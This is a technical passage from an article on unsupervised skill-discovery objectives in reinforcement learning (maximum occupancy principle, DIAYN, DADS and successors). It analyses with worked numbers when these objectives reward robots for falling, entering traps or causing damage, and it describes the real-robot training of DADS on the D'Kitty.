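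In the first three worlds, the agents planned with known transition probabilities, so they could avoid death without having experienced it. The four-legged robot had to learn from experience. It trained for three million steps, the first 20,000 of them random, and could learn that falling was fatal only by falling. The trained policy avoids death, but this does not make training safe.

### Death has to be in the model

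The trap has zero value because the modellers gave it only one action. A real robot at the foot of a stairwell can usually still send commands to its motors, even if nothing moves. If all four commands remain available, then with β = 0 the foot of the stairs is worth 138.6 nats, the same as the open room, and the robot has no reason to avoid it. In the simulation of a four-legged robot, the researchers chose to end the run when the robot fell. This is much less work than writing a reward for walking, but someone still had to label the fallen state as terminal.

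Small changes to the formula also affect whether the agent avoids death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried measuring the agent's choices relative to a uniform choice among the available actions, which subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions from the reward. The agent then earns ln 4 − ln 4 = 0 per step in the open room and ln 1 − ln 1 = 0 in the trap, so it has no preference between them. In the four rooms, it died very quickly.

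Kiefer makes the most general form of this objection. He compares the principle with two other theories of behaviour without external rewards. In *empowerment*, agents seek states where their actions most influence what they later observe. In *active inference*, agents seek outcomes that they prefer in advance and observations that reduce their uncertainty. Kiefer argues that all three maximise entropy under a constraint, which the maximum occupancy principle leaves unstated. Physically, an agent that dies loses the boundary between itself and its surroundings, and the whole system becomes more disordered. An agent that valued entropy wherever it occurred should therefore find death "*attractive*". An agent following the principle stays alive only because the model separates an agent, with a repertoire of actions, from everything else.

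The simulations include that separation, so Kiefer's objection does not invalidate them. But it limits what they imply for a machine whose designers have not specified which conditions count as its end.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), who support the principle, extend it in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* to agents that cannot see the whole state of their world. They set the value of every state with zero energy to zero by hand. They agree that survival comes from how the model treats such states, but note that the agent needs no list of preferred outcomes.

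Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's agent lives on a 5 × 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. The food comes and goes, and the agent has to visit a corner to see whether it has any, so it plans using a running estimate for each corner. It roams between the corners when it has more than about 15 of a maximum 30 units of energy, and heads for food when it has less. They compared it with an active-inference agent, using a setting at which the two lived about equally long and chose their actions about equally randomly. The occupancy agent travelled between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active-inference agent 3.8 times. When they made the active-inference agent less random, it lived longer but explored less, and its state entropy fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats over the range they tested. If only survival matters, an agent can therefore do better than one that follows the maximum occupancy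 principle.

Neither version of the principle rewards information for its own sake. Viteri and colleagues built a five-state world in which one opening action reveals how the world works. With α = β = 1, the best policy with a fixed rule for each state takes that action only a third of the time. Such an agent might not try to find out where the traps are unless the knowledge also gave it more varied paths later.

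### Harm that leaves the agent's options open

The principle penalises a loss of options, not irreversibility itself. If every room in the basement offers four directions, as every room upstairs does, the robot incurs no penalty for falling down the stairs, even though it can never come back. If the basement rooms offer five, each has a value of ln 5 / 0.01 = 160.9 nats, which is higher than that of a room upstairs.

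The same holds for damage to other things. Suppose a robot always has four ways to move and a vase within reach, which it can knock over but not mend. Breaking the vase leaves it with its four moves and a future worth 138.6 nats. While the vase is whole, the robot has a fifth action, knocking it over, but keeping that option adds only 2.4 nats. Under the formula for the best policy, with β = 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot knocks the vase over with a probability of 2.3% at each step, and breaks it within 100 steps in 91% of runs. If the vase blocks a doorway, so that breaking it opens a fifth direction, the probability rises to 20% per step. In contrast, the same formula made the robot avoid its own trap for longer than any machine could run.

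Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' own experiment with a second creature supports the same conclusion. An agent shares a 5 × 5 arena with a pet that wanders at random. Neither can die. A fence across the middle stops the pet but not the agent, and the agent can open or close it with a lever in one corner. With β = 0, the fence was open only about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time confined to the side where it started. The agent used the lever because it offered one more action to choose from, and confining the pet did not lower the agent's objective. With β = 1, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time, because a free pet makes the next state harder to predict.

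The researchers call this a basic form of altruism. It requires the designers to include the pet's position in the state and to give unpredictable results enough weight. That same weight drew the cart to the faulty half of its track. The objective also rewards only the pet's unpredictability, so a pet asleep in one place adds nothing to the return, and one that runs about in panic adds as much as one that is playing.

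## DIAYN and skills told apart by the states they reach

An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle learns a single, variable way of behaving. DIAYN, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*, trains a set of skills at once. It rewards each skill for reaching states from which that skill can be identified. If only one of a robot's skills ever leaves it lying at the foot of the stairs, that state identifies the skill perfectly, so DIAYN rewards the skill for ending there.

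### From label to reward

Training repeats five steps:

1. At the start of an episode, draw a label z from N labels, each with probability p(z) = 1/N, and keep it until the episode ends.
2. Let the policy choose actions from the current state and the label.
3. Feed each state to a *discriminator*, a second neural network that outputs q(z|s), the estimated probability that label z is running.
4. Give the agent the reward ln q(z|s) − ln p(z) for the label that is actually running.
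5. Train the discriminator to identify labels better, and the policy to collect more reward.

The reward is zero when the discriminator gives all N skills equal probability, and ln N when it gives the correct skill probability 1. It is negative when the state is more typical of other skills, so that the correct skill's probability q is below 1/N. With four skills and q = 0.05, the reward is ln(0.05 × 4) = −1.61. If the discriminator is exact, the reward averaged over all skills equals the mutual information between states and labels, which is at most ln N.

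The discriminator uses states because an observer cannot see every difference in action. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example that an observer cannot tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move.

Their full objective also includes the actions A. It adds the action entropy H(A|S) to the mutual information between states and labels, then subtracts whatever the actions reveal about the label once the state is known. The sum simplifies to

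H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

The first term, H(Z), is fixed at ln N because all labels are equally likely. The discriminator's reward is used to increase −H(Z|S). The last term is the action entropy of each skill, which had a weight of 0.1 in the experiments. It is meant to push skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly will sometimes stray and can remain recognisable only by keeping well away from the states that other skills use.

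DIAYN also fixes the label probabilities, so every skill keeps its share of the training, including any skill that ends in a wreck. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned the probabilities instead. It ran the more distinctive skills more and more often, and the rest got no practice. When Eysenbach and colleagues learned the probabilities in this way, the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten.

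### The gridworld proof

To show what the objective favours, Eysenbach and colleagues analysed an n × n grid where the agent can move up, down, left or right. They assumed two skills and episodes so long that the starting cell does not matter. One skill stays in the top half and the other in the bottom half, each spending equal time in all its cells. Any cell then identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) = 0 and the mutual information is ln 2, the maximum for two skills. This even partition is therefore optimal without the action-entropy term.

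With the term at full weight, the partition falls slightly short, because a skill at the border has to avoid the move that would take it across. The shortfall is at most ln 4/(2n), or 0.07 nats on a 10 × 10 grid. Shorter borders reduce it, so dividing a building at a doorway scores higher than dividing it through the middle of a room. A one-way drop is an even better border, because a skill at the bottom can act completely at random without crossing back.

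The paper's main text calls the even partition the unique optimum, but the proof shows only that it is one of the optima. Two skills that stay in opposite corners of the grid also score ln 2, so only action entropy separates the two solutions. In a corner, two of the four moves hit a wall and leave the agent in place, so a skill that stays there can have an action entropy of ln 2 = 0.69, while one that roams half of a 10 × 10 grid has about 1.32. With an entropy weight of 0.1, roaming adds 0.06 nats per step to the objective, compared with 0.69 for being told apart.

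### What the simulated robots learned

Eysenbach and colleagues trained skills for three simulated robots. The half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips, and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump, rotate in place, walk in curves and flip onto its back.

The paper's introduction lists "face flops" alongside running forwards and backflips as examples of what the method can learn. In one test, the researchers took a recorded sequence of states and used the discriminator to find the skill most likely to have produced it. The method imitated a half-cheetah standing upright, flipping, and planting its face on the ground, but not doing a handstand.

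The skills' scores on the standard benchmark tasks, which reward running forwards, varied very widely. Some hopper skills stood or hopped for the whole episode and scored at least 1,000, others dived backwards and scored between 100 and 1,000, and others fell over at once and scored less than 100. This spread is an advantage for people who want a ready stock of behaviours, since they can pick a good skill and ignore the rest, but the robot has to practise all of them.

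### A wreck of one's own

In this example, the wheeled robot has four skills and 100-step episodes. Three skills keep to the corridor, the workshop and the storeroom. The fourth drives over the edge on step 5 and lies at the foot of the stairs for the remaining 95 steps. Once the discriminator has learned to identify the fourth skill from that location, the skill earns the maximum reward, ln 1 − ln(1/4) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, on each of those 95 steps.

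| Where the fourth skill spends the last 95 steps | q(z\|s) | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a wreck that no other skill reaches | 1 | 1.386 | 131.7 |
| In a harmless room that no other skill uses | 1 | 1.386 | 131.7 |
| In a room or wreck shared with one other skill | 1/2 | 0.693 | 65.8 |
| In a wreck that all four skills share | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nowhere, because the fall ended the episode | – | – | 0 |

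Ending in the wreck is worth as much to a skill as ending in an empty harmless room, and twice as much as sharing the workshop with another skill. The building has only three harmless places, so the best set of four skills sends one down the stairs.

DIAYN's reward for a wreck that only one skill reaches grows at first, because more visits give the discriminator more examples, and then stays at its maximum. By contrast, the reward for a trap shrinks as visits accumulate under state entropy, and a trap with a single action has no value under the maximum occupancy principle.

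The action-entropy term offers little protection. If the wrecked robot can still send four commands to its motors, it can choose among them at random with no risk of straying and collect the full bonus of 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139 per step. If only one action remains, it loses the 0.139 but keeps the 1.386.

In an appendix, Eysenbach and colleagues explain why the reward subtracts ln p(z), even though the policy doesn't affect this term. They imagine episodes that never end and skills that all finish in one absorbing state, "with all sensors broken". The discriminator can then do no better than chance, so with four skills ln q(z|s) is −1.386 at every step. Subtracting ln p(z) adds 1.386 and brings the reward to zero. Restarting the simulator at that point therefore doesn't change the total reward, since the agent would have earned zero at every later step.

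Their other reason concerns survival. Without the baseline, the reward is ln q(z|s), which is never positive, and an agent does best to end the episode as soon as possible. With it, the reward is at least zero as long as the discriminator does better than chance, which encourages the agent to stay alive. (They note that designers can drop the baseline for tasks such as MountainCar, where finishing early is the aim.)

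"Alive" here means only that the episode is still running. If a fall ends the episode, a skill that falls on step 5 loses nearly all its reward. If the episode continues, the same fall may not reduce its reward. The standard hopper simulation ends when the robot falls, yet some hopper skills fell over immediately. Those falls came from training's failure to find the optimum rather than from the objective, under which a skill that stayed upright and recognisable would have earned far more.

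The example of broken sensors also depends on every skill breaking them. If only one skill does so and the discriminator receives a blank reading, that skill earns a reward of 1.386 per step for the rest of the episode, because no other skill produces blank readings.

Designers can reduce the incentive by limiting the discriminator's input. For one ant task, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving the discriminator only the robot's centre of mass, so that skills have to differ in where the robot goes, and this restriction improved performance. If the input is only the position on the floor, the discriminator cannot distinguish an ant on its back from one standing in the same spot, so turning over earns nothing by itself. But the restriction would not keep the wheeled robot upstairs, because the discriminator can still distinguish the foot of a stairwell by its position.

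### Does every distinguishable state earn a reward?

DIAYN's reward has a maximum, which the agent can approach without visiting every state. With four skills the maximum is 1.386. A discriminator that is right with 90% confidence already gives 1.281, and certainty adds only 0.105. Once every skill is recognisable, the agent gains nothing by visiting more states, so the reward does not push it into every hazard or other state it can tell apart.

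*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sets of four skills in a small maze. In the first set, each skill stays in its own cell, so H(S) = ln 4, H(S|Z) = 0 and the mutual information is ln 4. In the second, each skill splits its time evenly between two cells of its own, so the set covers twice as many cells. H(S) is then ln 8 and H(S|Z) is ln 2, so the mutual information is still ln 4.

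In the ten-state example, with nine harmless states and one trap, the result therefore depends on the number of skills. With nine or fewer, each skill can have its own harmless state, and the objective reaches its maximum without the trap. With ten, reaching the maximum of ln 10 = 2.303 requires one skill to occupy the trap. If all ten stay out, at least two must share a state, and the best score is 2.164. An agent that maximises state entropy visits a hazard it can leave, no matter how many harmless states there are, whereas DIAYN needs the hazard only when there are too few harmless states to tell the skills apart.

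A real robot has far more distinguishable harmless states than skills, so it seldom runs out of them. The objective then rewards walking in a circle and lying on its back equally, and the outcome depends on which the agent finds first.

That makes early training important. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, compared the rewards for familiar and new states. With N skills, the agent earns up to ln N in a familiar state that belongs to one skill. The discriminator has no data on a state that no skill has visited. If it therefore gives every skill equal probability, the reward is ln(1/N) + ln N = 0. With ten skills, the agent would then earn up to 2.303 per step for staying in states that identify its skill and nothing for entering new ones. If the designers instead add a "background" class for unfamiliar states, the reward for entering one falls towards minus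 infinity.

They tested this in two-dimensional mazes with ten skills and 50-step episodes, using a simplified version of DIAYN without its action-entropy objective. In a maze of rooms joined by narrow passages, most skills went to different parts of the first room and did not get beyond the states that an untrained, random policy had already reached. In a corridor, moving the starting point from the centre to the left produced completely different skills.

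The zero reward for unseen states is an idealisation, though. Campos and colleagues plotted what their trained discriminator had learned, and it extended the division between skills into parts of the maze that no skill had visited. A skill distinguished by going east would probably earn just as much further east, so the reward gives it no reason to turn back or continue. Skills can also learn to cross states that earn little reward to reach states that earn more. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, the agent started in a narrow hallway, where all skills looked alike, and learned to leave it for a large room where the skills could separate.

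Le Tolguenec and colleagues measured coverage in three mazes and three robot tasks, as a percentage of the best coverage that any run achieved. Each skill-based method had six skills. DIAYN's average ranged from 44% in the hardest maze to 81% in the easiest. Their own method, which steers each skill towards states that the skills as a group have seldom visited, ranged from 82% to 100%. DIAYN still covered more in all six tasks than random network distillation, which rewards a single policy for reaching unfamiliar states.

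Poor coverage has mixed effects on safety. A robot that never leaves the first room cannot fall down a stairwell at the far end of the building. But the skills it learns come largely from the states that random actions reach. If random motor commands tend to topple the robot, the discriminator can learn to recognise different ways of lying on the floor among its first states, and nothing in the reward discourages them.

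Improving DIAYN's coverage exposes the agent to distant hazards again. Campos and colleagues split training into three stages. They first collect states spread evenly over the whole environment, then assign a label to each region, and finally train the policy to reach the region that matches its label. Without a list of valid states, the first stage needs something like maximum state-entropy exploration, which carries the same dangers for a physical robot. With this kind of exploration, their method reached all parts of a simple maze. In the maze with narrow passages, exploration failed and they had to supply the states themselves.

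The same design lets people intervene by choosing which states go into the first stage. When Campos and colleagues drew states only from the right-hand side of a tree-shaped maze, all the skills went there. Limiting what the discriminator sees could not have done this, because it controls which differences count, not where the agent should go.

A low ceiling also means that skills may differ only in trivial ways. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that mutual information mostly assigns behaviours to labels and does little to create worthwhile behaviours. Small differences may satisfy the objective if they are easy to detect. In the paper's method, the agent receives a discriminator reward for its skills while playing a competitive game against earlier versions of itself.

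To compare methods, Rho and colleagues had a language model describe videos of each skill and measured how much the descriptions differed in meaning. On the ant and a humanoid robot, their method's skills scored about twice as high as those of the best of three earlier methods, which included DIAYN. On a robot arm, they scored 28% higher. In both ant games, an agent that falls loses, so the rules give it a reason to stay upright, which the discriminator reward does not.

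### Skills at the corners

So far the number of labels has been fixed. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked which skills maximise mutual information when the number of skills is unlimited and the method also sets how often each one is run.

They treat each policy's state distribution as a point. For the robot on one floor, the point's four coordinates are the shares of time the robot spends in each of the four places. A mixture of policies has the weighted average of their state distributions, so the achievable points form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners. A corner is a state distribution that no mixture of other policies can reproduce.

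Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the overall state distribution to each skill's own:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(z) · KL( p(s|z) ‖ p(s) )

Here p(s) is the state distribution averaged over all the skills, and the divergence measures how far one skill's distribution is from that average. With an exact discriminator, the divergence also equals the skill's average reward per step. If one skill is further from the average than another, running it more often raises the score. At the optimum, every skill in use is equally far from the average, and no available policy is further away. Moving probability from a point inside the polytope to the corners also raises the score, so all the skills lie at corners.

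In the ten-state example, the relevant corners are the policies that go to one state and stay there. The optimum uses each of the ten in a tenth of runs, including the one that stays in the trap permanently. Leaving out that skill lowers the objective by 0.105 nats, the same amount as with state entropy.

This is a preference for extremes in a particular sense. A corner is extreme in how the agent divides its time, whatever its speed, height or risk of damage. A robot parked in the storeroom all day is at a corner, and so is a robot lying at the foot of the stairs. A backflip has no special status, unless it takes the robot through states that other skills don't reach. (Distance-maximising rewards, by contrast, pay for how far apart the skills' states are.)

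Still, when control is poor, a skill that ends in a trap can be the easiest to distinguish. Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that its best attempt to stay in the workshop leaves it there 60% of the time and in the corridor 40%. Its best attempt to stay in the corridor gives the reverse. The robot's position is then weak evidence of which skill is running, and the mutual information for this pair is only 0.02 nats. Replacing one of them with a skill that enters a pit raises it to 0.69 nats, because the robot cannot slip out and its position is therefore certain. If the method can use all three skills and choose how often to run each, it maximizes mutual information by putting the robot in the pit in 49.5% of runs.

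Fewer skills are in use than the polytope has corners. The number of skills in use is at most the number of states, unless extra corners happen to be equally far from the average. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With four states and four actions, the limits are four skills and 256 corners. A dangerous corner may therefore go unused, but only because it is too close to the average, not because it is dangerous.

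Skills at the corners can also be useful, because for any reward that depends only on the state, some best policy lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some such reward. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that the average state distribution of the optimal skills is the best starting point for learning a task that an adversary chooses to be as hard as possible. The proof assumes an idealised way of adapting to the task, which moves directly from one state distribution to another. It also lets the adversary pick any reward, including one for lying at the foot of the stairs, and designers who know that nobody will set that task don't need the corner that solves it.

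The analysis leaves out action entropy and gives each skill its own parameters, while DIAYN shares one network among a fixed set of equally likely labels. Skills at different corners can also be very similar. In *Task Adaptation from Skills*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give an example with five corners equally far from the average, where any three are enough to reach the maximum. One optimal choice of three includes two corners almost next to each other. They propose replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for the distance between states, and one of their algorithms can in theory find every corner. A robot that found every corner would learn every useful skill, but also every way of being wrecked that some reward could favour.

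### Varied answers from language models

In 2026 researchers applied the same kind of objective to text. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, wanted language models to give different answers when asked the same question several times. This helps when a person or program can check the answers and needs only one to be right. They put a strategy number from 1 to 5 in front of each question, which serves as the label z. The model's answer takes the place of the robot's path, and each token (a word or part of a word) earns

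ln [ probability of the token given this number / its average probability over all five numbers ]

A token typical of one number can receive a reward of up to ln 5 = 1.61, whether or not the answer is correct. Shah and colleagues therefore usually combined this reward with one for correct answers.

The effect is clearest in a small arithmetic test, where a model received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. When rewarded only for correctness, the model settled on one approach and solved 79% of the problems, whether it had one attempt or five. With the diversity term, it came to favour different arithmetic operations for different skill numbers. Five attempts, one per skill number, solved 90%, but a single attempt solved only 39%.

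On school-level word problems, the diversity term improved two of the three models' chances of getting at least one correct answer in five attempts, without making single answers worse. For Qwen 2.5-7B, the best gain over the original model was 7.0%, compared with 3.8% from rewarding correctness alone. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 3.6% and 2.8%. The third model, a smaller one already heavily trained in mathematical reasoning, gained 5.2% from the correctness reward alone and lost 9.8% when Shah and colleagues added the diversity term. They suggest that its small size and earlier training made it more sensitive to the new objective. The gains didn't carry over to programming problems, where the Llama model trained for diversity did substantially worse than the original.

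## DADS and skills with predictable results

Under DIAYN, a robot lying at the foot of the stairs earns the full reward at every step if no other skill ends up there. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) proposed DADS, which rewards changes of state instead. A skill earns reward when its label makes the next state easier to predict. If the robot can no longer move, the label doesn't help predict the next state, so the reward stops.

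### Rewarding the change

DADS maximises the mutual information between the next state S′ and the label Z, given the current state S:

I(S′;Z|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state given only the current state. It is high when different skills do different things from the same state. The second term is the uncertainty that remains when the skill label is also known, and it is low when each skill has a reliable result. In *DADS*, a blog post for general readers, Sharma (2020) calls the two aims diversity and predictability.

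The agent does not know the true probabilities, so it trains a neural network, the skill-dynamics model, to estimate q(s′|s,z), the probability of the next state given the current state and the label. Training alternates between fitting this model to the moves that the skills produce and improving the policy with the reward

r = ln [ q(s′|s,z) / average of q(s′|s,zᵢ) over L labels ]

With a small set of skills, DADS takes the average over all of them. Skill labels can also be continuous, such as points in a square, and DADS then takes the average over 500 labels drawn at random. Either way, DADS treats every skill as equally likely to be in state s, even if some never go there. Sharma and colleagues consider this reasonable for walking robots, whose skills should work from any state.

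Suppose the wheeled robot is in an open room and has four skills, which the model predicts will move it two units east, north, west and south respectively. The robot runs the east skill and moves 1.5 units east and 0.5 north. In DADS, the model predicts each skill's result with a mixture of four bell curves of fixed width. If we simplify this to a single curve of width 1, the likelihood of a move is proportional to exp(−D/2), where D is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual move.

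| Skill | Predicted move (east, north) | D | exp(−D/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| East (running) | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.779 |
| North | (0, 2) | 4.5 | 0.105 |
| West | (−2, 0) | 12.5 | 0.002 |
| South | (0, −2) | 8.5 | 0.014 |

The average of the last column is 0.225, so the reward is ln(0.779/0.225) = 1.24, close to the maximum of ln 4 = 1.386. If the wheels spin and the robot does not move, all four predictions are equally wrong and the reward is zero. If the robot slides two units north, where the north skill would have taken it, the reward is −2.65.

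### What a fall is worth

Suppose again that one of four skills drives over the edge on step 5. If the fallen robot cannot move, its next state is the same whatever the skill label, so an accurate model makes the same prediction for all four skills. DADS therefore gives no reward for the remaining 95 steps, while DIAYN would give 131.7. A skill that stays upstairs and keeps moving in its own recognisable way can receive up to 1.386 per step under DADS, so the agent has a reason to avoid the trap.

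This protection has two gaps. First, if only one skill ever falls down the stairs, the model has no data on what the other skills would do at the bottom. It may wrongly predict that they would drive away, and lying still would then look distinctive and earn a reward. Second, a robot that can still roll around the basement, or wave an arm while lying on its side, can keep earning rewards there by making recognisable movements.

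Flips are different because the robot can usually carry on afterwards. Sharma and colleagues report that DADS discourages the simulated half-cheetah from flipping because its landings are harder to predict. With DADS, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards with several gaits. The ant's skills rarely turned it over, and the humanoid, which collapses easily, learned stable ways of walking. DIAYN had taught the half-cheetah to flip and fall over. This comparison suggests that DADS produces less flipping than DIAYN, but Sharma and colleagues judged the skills by eye and did not count flips.

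The formula only partly supports their explanation. Suppose one of three skills always lands the cheetah two units forward, another always lands it two units back, and the third, a flip, lands it in either place with equal probability. With an exact model, the flip earns ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the other two earn ln 2 = 0.69. Now suppose the flip instead leaves the cheetah on its back in one of ten equally likely postures that the other skills can't reach. Each posture has a probability of 0.1 under the flip and an average of 0.033 over the three skills, so the flip earns ln 3 = 1.10, the maximum.

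An unpredictable result therefore lowers the reward only when it could be mistaken for the result of another skill. The same follows from writing the objective as H(Z|S) − H(Z|S,S′), which measures how well a move identifies the skill. A real flip probably loses most of its reward in the air, because the motors have little influence there and every skill leads to much the same landing. A robot that could land a backflip cleanly every time would lose no reward for doing one.

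### Harm with a predictable result

Many kinds of damage are easy to predict. Suppose a robot arm has four skills for moving a cup. Three of them push it to three different spots on the table and succeed 80% of the time, and each failure is equally likely to leave the cup at either of the other two spots. The fourth pushes it over the edge and always succeeds. Averaged over successes and failures, a push along the table earns a DADS reward of 0.75, while the push over the edge earns 1.386. The harmful skill earns more because a cup pushed over the edge always falls, while friction makes it less certain where a sliding cup will stop.

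How the fall affects later reward depends on which parts of the state count. If only the cup's position counts and the arm cannot reach the floor, no skill produces any reward after the fall, so the agent gets more reward by saving that push for the end of the episode. If the positions of the arm's joints count too, the arm can keep making recognisable movements in the air, so losing the cup doesn't necessarily reduce the agent's reward.

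Emukpere, Wu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Unsupervised skill discovery for robotic manipulation through automatic task generation* that maximising mutual information does not by itself produce useful and safe manipulation. They attribute this to the many things in the environment that a robot may have to affect.

### Stable or merely still

Predictable skills are useful for planning. Sharma and colleagues trained a controller to steer the simulated ant to a goal by choosing a skill every ten steps. The controller succeeded with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills, each of which took the ant to very different places on different runs.

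However, holding a pose is the most predictable thing a robot can do. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured the distance between the states at the start and end of an episode. For both the half-cheetah and the ant, skills from DADS and DIAYN changed the state less than random actions did. When Park and colleagues used the skills to get the half-cheetah over hurdles, both methods did worse after two million episodes of skill training than after half a million, mainly because the skills had shifted towards holding poses.

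The differences between skills can be tiny. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) describes how an agent could signal its label by lifting the end of its arm either 9 cm or 10 cm. The two movements look the same, but a good predictor can tell them apart. Adding noise to the predictor's input forces the skills to differ more.

An agent trained with DADS may avoid flips partly because it avoids moving much. The objective tends to produce stillness but doesn't guarantee it, since Sharma and colleagues' agents ran and walked.

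Park and colleagues' remedy was to reward skills for the distance they cover in the state space, and the flips reappeared. Their half-cheetah learned to roll forwards and backwards, and two of the ant's sixteen skills were flips. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, a simulated cheetah trained from camera images with METRA, a later method that also rewards distance, flipped in more than 70% of test episodes.

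### Training the D'Kitty

In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained DADS on a physical D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 motors. The original algorithm uses only data from the current policy. Their version, off-DADS, also reuses data from earlier policies, and it learned up to four times as efficiently in simulation.

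Two D'Kitties trained in a 4 m × 4 m walled area while five cameras tracked their positions. An overhead support kept each robot's three cables from tangling. The policy received 43 numbers, including joint angles and tilt, but the skill-dynamics model received only the robot's x-y position. An episode lasted up to 200 steps, or about 20 seconds, and ended early if the robot tilted more than about 25°.

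The experiment ran over three days. Effective training time was 20 hours, including hardware maintenance, and yielded about 300,000 steps of data.

| Training time | What the robots did |
|---|---|
| First hour | learned to stay upright, which made episodes longer |
| Next few hours | moved mostly at random while trying to stay up |
| 5 to 6 hours | walked with a regular gait, in fairly random directions |
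| A few hours later | used that gait to go in specific directions |
| About 16 hours | went reliably in several directions and kept adding more |

The robots ended up with two gaits for different directions of travel. Sharma and colleagues think the cables' restraint made the robots more likely to use several gaits and simpler, more reliable movements.

The robot learned early to stay upright because of the tilt limit, which ended the episode when it fell and so forfeited later reward, as happens under DIAYN. Without the limit, a robot sliding along on its back would have earned as much reward as one that walked the same path. Sharma's blog post accurately describes the training as free of environmental rewards and "hand-crafted exploration strategies", but people still decided what counted as a fall and built the walls.

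They also had to keep intervening:

- **Falls.** The researchers tried a scripted routine for getting up, which was slow and did not always work. The alternative was a detector that let training continue if the robot was upright and otherwise waited for a person to right it. This was faster, but the detector sometimes started an episode before the robot was ready, so they had to filter out the bad episodes.
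- **Boundaries.** Once the robots could walk, they reached the edges of the area, where tracking was noisy and there was little room to explore. Moving them back to the centre was harder than righting them. Halfway through training, the researchers enlarged the area as far as they could and recalibrated the cameras. It was still too small, so they shortened episodes from 200 steps to 100, then 80, then 60, until the short episodes began to harm learning.
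- **Collisions.** Two robots in one space could run into each other, and the risk grew as they learned to move. About two-fifths of the way through, the researchers took one of them out.
- **Wear.** Random exploration loosened screws and sometimes wrecked motors. Capping motor power at about half the maximum avoided the need for replacements.

After training, the researchers ran randomly chosen skills in 20 trials of 100 steps (10 seconds) each. The robot travelled 2.17 m on average and fell once, a rate of 5%. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. At 5% per 10 seconds, the robot would have about a 26% chance of falling during a minute of walking.

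For navigation, a planner used the skill-dynamics model to simulate where different skills would take the robot, ran the most promising one for a short time, and then planned again. The D'Kitty walked to a goal box this way without further training. Sharma and colleagues show the routes in pictures and videos but give no success rate. Because the model predicts only position, the planner cannot detect in advance that a skill will tip the robot over.

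Later work on real robots has put a limit on falls into the training objective itself, as *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* does.

### Choosing which differences count

Restricting the model to x-y position is a common choice. Sharma, Gu and colleagues did this for the simulated ant, and restricted DIAYN's discriminator in the same way so that DIAYN could learn competitive walking skills. Eysenbach and colleagues had already tried a similar restriction using the ant's centre of mass. The restriction discourages skills that only hold a pose, because the robot has to move to different places for its skills to be told apart. It also made the results of DADS skills more consistent.

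Park and colleagues object that someone has to choose the dimensions by hand, and that an agent restricted to position neglects every skill except moving around. For safety, that neglect is both good and bad. Suppose a vase stands in the wheeled robot's way. If the model predicts the whole state, including the vase, breaking it is one more way to make a skill distinct. If the model predicts only the robot's position, there is no reward for breaking the vase or for sparing it. The robot takes whichever route makes its movement more recognisable, so it drives through the vase if steering round it would make its final position less certain.

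Damage to the robot affects its reward only if it changes how the robot moves. A broken wheel motor would lower the reward for the rest of the episode, while a cracked camera that the policy does not use would have no effect. The restriction also does not make the chosen dimensions safe. In the ant and half-cheetah tests in *COLLIE* (2026), agents trained with skill-learning methods that lacked safety guidance often entered areas that the designers had marked as hazardous.

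Sharma, Ahn and colleagues used the same approach with a simulated three-fingered hand, the D'Claw, which had to turn a valve. They gave the model only the valve's angle, so that the hand would learn to turn the valve instead of just waving its fingers. The hand learned to turn it in both directions. That reward would not discourage a grip that strained the fingers.

The dimensions can also be quantities other than position. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated quadruped to get past obstacles by adding a diversity reward to a simple reward for moving forward. They chose body height as the dimension for climbing and crawling, and forward speed for leaping over gaps. Partway through training on the crawling task, some skills lowered the body enough to pass under the obstacle, while others made the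 robot jump and lose its balance. A robot on its belly after a fall is also at an unusual height, so using body height can reward the fall itself, which using x-y position would not.

In their method, the task reward limits how long the agent pursues diversity. The algorithm raises the weight of the diversity reward when diversity helps with the task and lowers it when it does not. On the leaping task, the weight started at 10 and gradually fell, while the share of skills that crossed the gap rose from 43% to 97%. The researchers then had a real robot leap over a gap. An agent that trains without a task has no task reward to determine which differences it should stop pursuing.

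*Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that restricts the values of a dimension as well as the choice of dimensions. The method splits the state into parts, each with its own label and predictor. If designers want a part to stay within a range, they fix its predictor so that outside the range it gives every label equal probability and the agent earns no diversity reward from that part. With this change, a simulated robot that earned reward only near a whiteboard learned various ways of wiping it. The agent can still leave the range, and will if it can earn more reward from the other parts of the state than it loses by leaving.

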